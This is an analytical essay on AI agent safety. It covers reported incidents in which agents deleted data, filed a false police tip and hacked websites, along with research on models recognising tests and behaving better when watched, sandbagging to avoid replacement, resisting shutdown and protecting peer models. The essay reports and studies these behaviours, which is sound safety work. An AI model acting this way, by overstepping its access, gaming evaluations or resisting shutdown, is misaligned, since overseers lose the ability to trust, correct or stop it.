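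Judging by these answers, the PocketOS incident was mostly an accident. A scoped key, a delay or a separate backup would have prevented the damage, whatever the agent's reason for acting. Only the agent's search for a key resembles the incidents that worry people who see agents' decisions as a separate hazard. That search was short, the agent happened to find a key that worked, and there is no sign that it was trying to avoid notice.

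### The disclosures of autumn 2026

Some later incidents fit the engineering view just as well. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. According to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

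One of the random pages was an appeal for information about a killing. The model wrote that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. It submitted the tip on 18 July, and the police system treated the message as spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it is satisfied with its monitoring.

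The table compares PocketOS and the false tip with the sabotage that Lynch and colleagues simulated.

| | PocketOS deletion | False murder tip | Gemini's secret sabotage (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden? | By the rule's purpose, not its wording | Not explicitly | Yes, the lead had made a final decision |
| Did the agent register this? | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, and it looked for a way to avoid notice |
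| Did the act serve the task? | Yes, as the agent understood it | Yes, the task was to use the page | No, it defeated the task |
| Effect of more capability | Fewer wrong guesses, perhaps more searching for access | Probably less likely | Better concealment; effect on frequency unclear |

The last row matters most for the future, because if progress makes a type of failure rarer, developers can treat it as a fault in an immature product. Gemini's sabotage is harder to classify because 10 of the other 11 models never secretly sabotaged work, and several of those 10 are among the most capable. How often a model sabotages work seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on its general ability.

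Anthropic's October report also contained cases that look less accidental. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that one agent submitted a federal form after being told not to, and that another exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. In September, OpenAI disclosed similar cases in which agents hacked government websites to collect data. All of these acts served the agents' tasks, which makes them more like the attack on Hugging Face than like Gemini's sabotage.

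Reward hacking, in the loose sense of getting a result by forbidden means, therefore accounts for much of what companies have reported from real systems. Such failures follow a goal, but the goal usually comes from the task people set. This supports part of each rival view. Engineers can often anticipate how an agent will fail, since one told to obtain paid data may well try to get past the payment page. But its attempts, like those of the agents in July, will not be independent accidents.

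Consistency alone is still a poor sign of a wrong goal. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during security tests. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured test environment built by an outside firm had connected the models to the internet. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

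Measured by bias and variance, four attacks on the same sort of target would look like steady pursuit of a harmful goal. But if the model believed what it had been told, it was doing the exercise correctly, and the people who set up the test had made the mistake. Correcting the connection would remove the harm without changing the model. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a case that a misconfigured connection cannot explain. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

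## Whether testing before release can bound the hazard

Before a company releases an agent, it needs to estimate how often the agent will take unauthorised actions. For an ordinary program, 3,000 tests without a failure would normally show, with 95% confidence, that it fails in fewer than one run in a thousand. This assumes that the testers can recognise a failure, that the tests resemble real use, and that the program behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI agents, and the last is the biggest problem.

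### Missing specifications and unfamiliar conditions

Even people who build tests for a living struggle to specify what an agent should do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates airline customer service, but kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier review had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in the other 24. A company cannot expect to do better at listing everything an agent must not do across all its possible jobs. Anthropic's instructions to the model that sent Philadelphia's police a false tip did not rule out filling in forms, so a tester who checked the model's actions against those instructions might have passed it.

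Tests can also leave out conditions that matter. Suppose one real task in a hundred is of a kind the testers never tried. An agent could pass any number of tests on the other kinds and still fail every task of this kind, for an overall failure rate of 1%. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents concentrated on exercises that no OpenAI model had solved, so a trial run of solvable exercises would probably have missed most of the trouble.

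Some conditions are hard to reproduce in the time available for testing. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before its staff began using the model widely as an agent. According to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the security think tank IST, the most concerning behaviour emerged only in the monitored internal use that followed. The company was worried about long runs on networked systems, and a day is too short to test those properly.

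Engineers know both problems from ordinary software. More varied tests help with both, but they help much less if the agent can tell that it is being tested.

### A clean record from a misbehaving agent

Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested evaluation awareness. Consider an agent that misbehaves in 1% of its real runs. It recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in all of those, and it treats the remaining tests as real work. If p is the rate of misbehaviour in real use and r is the share of tests the agent recognises, then:

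rate of misbehaviour in tests = p(1 − r) = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

chance of 3,000 clean tests = (1 − 0.0005)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

The agent therefore has a 22% chance of passing every test. If it did, its testers would conclude that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.1% of runs, when the true rate is at least ten times that. If the agent could not recognise tests, its chance of passing all 3,000 would be 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 12 trillion.

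Recognition matters only if it changes what the agent does. Let s be the share of misbehaviour that recognition prevents, so that s is 1 if the agent always behaves well once it recognises a test, and 0 if recognition makes no difference. Then n clean tests are worth only n(1 − rs) ordinary ones, and the usual 95% bound becomes:

p < 3 / [n(1 − rs)]

The table applies this to 3,000 clean tests. Its third column assumes that the agent really misbehaves in 1% of runs.

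| Tests recognised (r) | Misbehaviour prevented (s) | Chance of a clean record | Upper bound on the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 12 trillion | 0.1% |
| 95% | Half | 1 in 7 million | 0.19% |
| 95% | All | 22% | 2% |
| 99% | All | 74% | 10% |

Testers would need 60,000 clean tests to restore the 0.1% bound for the agent in the third row. If an agent recognised every test and behaved well in each one, no number of clean tests would establish the bound.

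The calculation may overstate how much testing reveals, because it assumes that the tests an agent fails to recognise are as revealing as the rest. A scenario designed to elicit misbehaviour may produce more of it than an ordinary task and also look more like a test. But a model might instead behave worse in a test because it predicts that its actions will have no real consequences. In that case s is negative and testing overstates the danger.

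Testers can correct the bound if they know r and s. Researchers have measured the first much more thoroughly than the second.

### How often models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), working with the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its main purpose was to get a task done or to evaluate the AI. They scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

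The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. AUROC measures how well a model distinguishes tests from real use, not the share of tests it recognises, so it can't be used as r in the formula. A high recognition rate also means little if a model classifies everything as a test. In a smaller experiment with two questions, six models classified genuine coding sessions as tests about half the time. A model that mistakes much of its real work for a test might behave well there too, and only the remaining misbehaviour would count towards p.

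The figures also come from models that were answering a question, so Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

Models seldom mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau studied six open models, whose internal activity they could read directly, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). They sampled three answers to each of 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of every model's answers contained no sign that it thought it was being tested. Yet a simple measurement of each model's internal activity separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations fairly well, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This measurement barely predicted which answers would mention a test.

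Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chat in style, and part of that signal may reflect style alone. Even so, the result suggests that a model's chain of thought may not reveal whether it has recognised a test. The same caution applies to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which counted only awareness that the models put into words. In 11 of its 15 models, under 5% of the reasoning showed signs of test awareness in any condition, and excluding the flagged answers did not explain away the effect under study.

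Anthropic looks inside its models during safety tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings, reports an April 2026 analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. In June, Anthropic described rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in the autumn, the company reported a figure of 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

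The 43% measures more than a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. A safety assessor also needs to know whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, and by how much, but the system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) gives little or no estimate of either.

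### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues concluded that some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as summarised in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of an Anthropic model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

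A quick experiment from November 2026 gives the clearest sign of a change. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding a line to a task with a tempting shortcut, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Being told about the test therefore prevented 79% of Fable 5.2's cheating and 7% of Fable 5.1's. The effect of recognition on Fable 5.2 could be larger, since the model may have suspected a test even without the added line.

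Fable 5.2 also had the lowest cheating rate on the wider benchmark this task came from, averaging about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model. The low rate may be a sign of honesty, but Fable 5.2 was also the first model whose cheating seemed to depend on being told about a test. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task for the comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative.

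Other studies found that models' awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour, or a mixed one. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open models, and the answers changed only slightly. Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted test awareness inside several models and found that safety-related behaviour shifted by different amounts and in different directions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently.

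Some models recognise a test and misbehave anyway. Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo in its chain of thought and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. The model still acted covertly and deliberately underperformed so that Meta would keep it in use. In July, OpenAI's agents also recognised that they were doing test exercises.

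These results make it unreasonable to dismiss every clean test as an act. But developers will have to measure s for each model, since two consecutive versions of the same product gave 7% and 79%. They can compare behaviour with and without a statement that the task is a test, as peralice did. They can also adjust a model's internal activity so that the model acts as though it were in real use, which worked for Hua and colleagues on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. Outside evaluators usually cannot use this second method because they lack access to the model's internals.

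### What reliability measurements find

Ordinary mistakes are easier to measure, because nobody expects a model to hide them. Two of the researchers behind *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* are Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology. With Rabanser and colleagues, they took ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car safety and turned them into 12 measures in four groups:

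- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks set rules, and how much harm results.

The main measure of consistency uses the agent's success rate q on each task. It is the average over all tasks of:

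(2q − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts at a task scores 0.36 for consistency, while one that always fails scores a perfect 1 because its result is predictable.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks for a general assistant, running every task five times. Over that period, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents handled simulated technical failures well, but many still had trouble with rephrased requests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

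Much simpler questions show a similar gap. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

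Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The results still undermine the idea that a system able to do research-level mathematics must be reliable at simple tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

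None of these errors is a decision to do something forbidden. When a model miscounts mugs, for example, the wrong answer doesn't serve any goal the model might have. It is unclear whether the work that removes such errors will also reduce misaligned choices.

Some evidence suggests that testing before release might bound the hazard. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, including rules against making unauthorised changes and letting customers persuade them to bypass company policy. Most of the remaining violations were wrong charges or refunds. An AI model judged the violations, so the results are somewhat uncertain, but the improvement fits the expectation that a more capable agent better understands what its employer wants.

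The measures of consistency and robustness do not support that conclusion. An agent that deleted a company's invoices every time would score well on consistency. To measure robustness, the researchers made tools fail at random, sometimes by rejecting the agent's credentials, and compared its success rate with and without the failures. An agent scores well if it finishes the job despite them. The PocketOS agent also met a credential problem and kept going, by using a key that nobody had given it for that purpose. Both that and a sensible retry would raise the success rate, so the evaluation could catch the misuse only if its separate safety check included a rule against it.

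Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users do not share. They keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare but severe harm. Reliability work should therefore reduce accidents like the PocketOS deletion, but there is much less reason to expect it to reduce incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where persistence was part of the problem.

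### What field evidence and safety arguments add

Tests cannot establish very low failure rates, so engineers combine them with separate safety mechanisms, careful monitoring in service and a written argument that the whole system is safe enough. Rabanser and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI agents. A company might start with a sandboxed pilot, set minimum scores for wider use, and hold agents that act without human approval to a higher standard than those whose work a person checks.

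Staged release works well for the agent in the worked example. The agent misbehaves in 1% of real runs, so there is a 95% chance that it would misbehave at least once in the first 300. A company that released the agent to a few customers and watched it closely would probably learn more from those runs than from 3,000 tests. If the agent behaved well in real use only because it suspected it was being tested or monitored, customers would still benefit for as long as it suspected this.

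Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in real incidents during cybersecurity tests. Unlike the levels in IEC 61508, these grades have no failure rates attached.

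A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Writing the argument down lets others find weak points. Anthropic (2026) published a risk report along these lines for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It describes the threat, the specific pathways to harm, and the evidence, including how people use the model and experience with earlier ones. Three days later, Anthropic amended the report to clarify that its adversarial tests of the monitoring system had covered one key component and not the full system.

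Such an argument can survive a flawed test if its other supports don't depend on that test, but often they do. Li and colleagues point out that any safety case built on a benchmark that models easily recognise has to allow for different behaviour in real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Casper and Mindermann (2026) produced with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also reports that companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. It describes behaviour that undermines control, including evaluation awareness, as a major practical obstacle to safety testing. But it also gives the engineers some support, noting that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

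Field monitoring works only if somebody notices the misbehaviour, and Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false murder tip in its logs. A new version of a model may also behave differently from the old one, as the two Fable models did, so one version's good record does not guarantee the same from the next. Even one case of the most severe harms may be too many. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* calls monitoring after release necessary but insufficient for this reason, and adds that people might be unable to detect the worst incidents, trace them to their source or recover from them.

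Staged release also begins too late for agents that do damage during testing, as OpenAI's did. A safety argument for such an agent has to cover testing and internal use as well as release. It also has to show that, once a monitor raises an alarm, people can stop the agent before it does serious damage.

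## Whether an agent can be stopped and corrected

Someone who notices the billing program deleting current invoices can end the process, correct the date comparison and run the program again, and the program does nothing to prevent this. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) observed that people could correct the AI systems of the time just as easily. They expected this to change as systems became more capable, because the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described give an agent a reason to resist correction.

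People who control the computers an agent runs on can end its run without its consent. OpenAI's main difficulty in July 2026 was realising that it should end its agents' runs. An agent that anticipated a correction and acted first would be harder to deal with.

### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. Such a system lets people alter it or switch it off, and preferably helps them, without deceiving or manipulating them. It repairs its safety measures when they break, or at least reports the damage, and it creates other agents only if people can correct those too.

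They studied the crudest form of correction, a shutdown button, on an agent that maximises expected utility. A simplified example shows the difficulty. Finishing its task is worth 10 points to the agent, and there is an even chance that people will press the button. By giving up 1 point, the agent can make sure that people press it or that they don't. Its designers have to decide how many points it gets for shutting down when people press the button.

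If shutting down earns the agent 2 points, it averages 6 by leaving the button alone but gets 9 by making sure nobody presses it. If shutting down earns 20, it averages 15 by leaving the button alone but gets 19 by getting people to press it. Soares and colleagues considered setting the shutdown reward too high potentially very dangerous, because an agent might deliberately do harm to alarm people into pressing the button. If shutting down earns exactly 10, the agent gains nothing by influencing people either way.

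This balance, which researchers call utility indifference, is fragile. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that in one version, even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button upsets it. An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the button from damage.

Soares and colleagues argue that penalising deception and interference does not solve the problem either, because the agent still gains from any form of deception the penalty fails to cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive or interfere, but none of the proposals they examined met all their conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the problem to agents that act on incomplete information.

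### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different solution, which is to make the agent unsure what people want. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot believes its action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. The person knows which it is.

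- **Acting at once** is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average.
- **Switching itself off** is worth 0.
- **Letting the person decide** is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot therefore gains 4 points by leaving the off switch working. Nobody has to program it to obey, because its goal is already to avoid harm, and if the person switches it off, it learns that its action would have done harm.

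The benefit depends on the robot's doubt. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, it expects 10 points whether it asks or not. The benefit also depends on the person's judgement. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever way the facts lie. Letting the person decide is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This falls below the 4 points for acting at once if the person is wrong more than a third of the time. The table shows how much less error a more confident robot would tolerate.

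| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Person decides, never wrong | Person decides, wrong 10% of the time | Error rate above which the robot would rather not ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

A robot is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that wrongly believes it knows best would ignore the switch for the same reason. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what is best, because it would be of little use. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what is best only from the person. A robot with another source of information might have less reason to wait for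 the person's decision.

The result also depends on the robot's goal being what is best for the person. An agent with a different goal gains little from asking permission when it already knows the answer, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in that position.

### A mistake in the robot's goal

Carey objects that this approach makes the off switch depend on the rest of the robot working properly. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky action has. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it values the −50 outcome at +54.

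A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, because even its lowest estimate of the action's value is 2. The person loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs anything the robot could gain in the other cases. Adding a shutdown command does not help if the robot can weigh the command against its own estimate. The robot is still uncertain about what the person wants, but the possibilities it considers do not include the true one.

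If the designers instead hard-wire the robot to obey the command, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else. This earns 1 point in 90% of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.9. This protection fails if a faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey therefore wants shutdown to rely on one small module that engineers have verified separately. The US Food and Drug Administration reasoned similarly when it demanded a hardware interlock for the Therac-25.

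The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a disagreement over whether an agent's uncertainty about its reward is an advantage or a flaw. It also describes a third approach besides indifference and uncertainty, in which the agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it and so has no reason to prepare for an interruption.

None of these models describes how developers build today's agents, since a language model has no explicit table of points for its designers to balance. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theory leaves out what a capable model would learn from a request to stop. An urgent order is evidence that something has gone wrong, and an agent that gives any weight to people's wishes should take it into account. Thorstad's dog would rather eat whatever it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Experiments are needed to show whether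 a model would also obey.

### The Palisade experiments

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that first reported results in 2025. Thorstad describes a later version by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which covered 13 models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

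OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered it to 2%.

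Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. Palisade varied both the wording and the position of the instruction, which may explain why the reports differ.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about which instruction came first. The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored it more strictly, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. With no advance warning, Gemini complied at once in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the team warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply, the figure rose to 84%. When they made clear that this instruction took precedence over the maths, and explained what compliance involved, it reached 100%.

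Gemini still complied every time when the team added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of their runs with the clarified instructions. All three models accepted a shutdown that came after they had finished the maths. Gemini's reasoning also suggested confusion, since it often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, and that the experiment was better evidence of a risk of accidents than of misalignment.

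Gemini had no failures in a thousand runs, so its failure rate in that test is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This is weaker evidence about real use, because Gemini may have treated the test as a puzzle. The team also did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted shutdown most in Palisade's experiments.

### Replies to the ambiguity test

Palisade agreed that the models were probably trying to finish their task and said it had never claimed they wanted to survive. It added that the instruction giving shutdown priority had not eliminated resistance in every model it tested. It also pointed out that researchers can usually find wording that removes a particular behaviour, but that this does not explain its cause.

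Other critics argued that the theory of instrumental goals predicts that a model will resist shutdown to finish its task. They noted that the robot that fetches coffee has no goal of survival either. They expected explicit instructions to stop a model from resisting shutdown, but doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a model might find useful. A member of the DeepMind team replied that when people give a model a goal in its instructions, they can also limit the goal there. He would worry much more about a goal that the model carries from one job to the next.

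The July incident supports both sides. OpenAI's product instructions and scaffolding made such attacks much rarer in its later experiments, but confusion is a poor explanation for the behavior of agents that knew they were outside their task.

Thorstad is also cautious about Palisade's results because the experiments involved a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, and because most of the resistance that remained once the instructions asked for compliance came from one model. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene, but he does not accept that this makes them likely to resist when continuing would cause a catastrophe.

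### Newer models

Fortune (2026) reported in April that University of California researchers had found models acting to preserve other models, a behaviour the researchers call "peer preservation". It was more common when a model had information that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that models may be copying the human tendency to protect loved ones and strangers, or have a general aversion to harming other agents.

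Instructing an AI system to accept its own shutdown would not cover this behaviour. The behaviour is also a problem for companies that use one AI system to monitor another, because the monitor is supposed to report anything that could get the other system switched off.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated sabotage was also resistance to correction, although it was protecting another model rather than itself. But most of the other models in that experiment never secretly sabotaged the work, and Anthropic says it has removed the blackmail behavior from its newer models. The newer evidence therefore does not show that resistance rises steadily with capability. Developers can apparently train much of it away, at least in the situations they test.

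### Patching and retraining

Repairing the Therac-25's code could introduce new faults, but an engineer could read the code and work out which other parts depended on a changed instruction.

A company can also stop an agent with a bad tendency and go back to an earlier version of the model, if that version did not have the tendency. Otherwise it has to retrain the model, because no single instruction contains the tendency. Retraining adjusts weights that also affect other behaviour, so developers cannot tell in advance what the side effects will be. The unauthorised communication among OpenAI's agents was probably a side effect of training that added an ability, but training meant to remove a bad tendency changes the same kind of weights. After retraining, developers have to repeat the tests for behaviour they did not mean to change.

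They also need to know whether the lesson carries over to situations outside training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár modelled this with an agent that has learned a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to each situation. They assumed that every reward function consistent with good performance in training was equally likely. Whenever one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping the value of being shut down with the value of a state the agent could keep returning to produces another function that fits the training equally well but can favour staying on. When there are many such states, most of the possible functions favour staying on.

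Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes does not need separate training for albino ones, and he thinks modern models generalise similarly. This is a fair objection to the model, but generalisation can also go wrong, as it did when the CoinRun agent applied what it had learned in training competently but went to the wrong place.

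Training an agent to accept shutdown may also make it less useful, which Thorstad calls a "safety tax". Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in a simple grid game to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In Thorstad's example, the game lasts two steps unless the agent extends it to five, which gives it time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent extends the game, but one trained by Cullen's method chooses between the two lengths at random, and would do so however many coins the extra time could earn. Whether the training is worth this loss of usefulness depends on how likely the agent is to resist shutdown without it, which experiments have not yet established.

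### Degrees of loss of control

Switching an agent off may not end the harm. Stix and colleagues sorted losses of control into deviation, bounded and strict, based on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence covers both how hard it is to prevent the AI system from taking further harmful actions and how hard it is to interrupt the harm it has already started. A working off switch deals only with the first part of persistence. At PocketOS, for example, customers' trouble began the morning after the agent deleted the database.

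Stix and colleagues set the upper limit for a deviation at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They adapted this from the threshold the US government used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data counted as a national event.

| Degree | Severity and persistence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily stop | OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without permission after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option |
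| Bounded | Great damage that people can contain with difficulty | In an invented scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl; people take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow |
| Strict | The greatest possible harm, with no recovery | Human extinction, the outcome in four of the 12 scenarios they plotted |

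Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 publications and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Eight of those 12 fell into the bounded category. None was a deviation, so they think most writers do not have such minor events in mind when they discuss loss of control.

The method has a serious weakness as a way to judge whether people can stop an agent. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so each scenario gets the same score on both scales. The attack on Hugging Face probably cost far less than $1.4 billion, which would make it a deviation, like Operator's unwanted purchase. But OpenAI's agents escaped again after a repair, while the purchase was over as soon as it was made. A separate measure of persistence would give the two events very different scores.

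Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, recommends emergency plans that are easy to carry out. It also advises organisations to be prepared not to deploy a system at all in some cases.

### Microsoft's draft code and the Axios report

Some companies are starting to write rules that require AI models to accept being shut down. Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the draft should guide model development from 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) describes the draft as a sign of growing concern across the industry.

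Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement addresses what went wrong in July more directly than the first. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well a model would follow it. The company will have to train models on the rules and test the results, and both are difficult.

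Some people who work with the most advanced models doubt that such methods are keeping up. In November, the news site Axios published a report by Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources. The report described many employees at the two companies as no longer believing their strongest internal models could be safely released. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, summarises the sources as saying that the most advanced models had become difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even in internal tests.

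This is important testimony from people with access that outsiders lack, but the published accounts do not establish whether any of these models resisted being switched off or retrained. A model that gets out of a sandbox is hard to contain, but it may still stop when somebody ends its run.

Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited group, or stop training stronger models. Some insiders who spoke to Mills thought the problem could be fixed. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in internal tests, supports that point.

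## Autonomy and loss of controllability as the first warning signs

If a model can do damage before its developer releases it, people need a warning before the damage happens. Most proposed warnings concern an agent's autonomy and people's declining ability to direct, correct or stop it. Neither is harmful in itself. An agent that frees disk space all night without asking anyone, or keeps working for ten minutes after the administrator tells it to stop, may do no damage.

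### The case for watching these two properties

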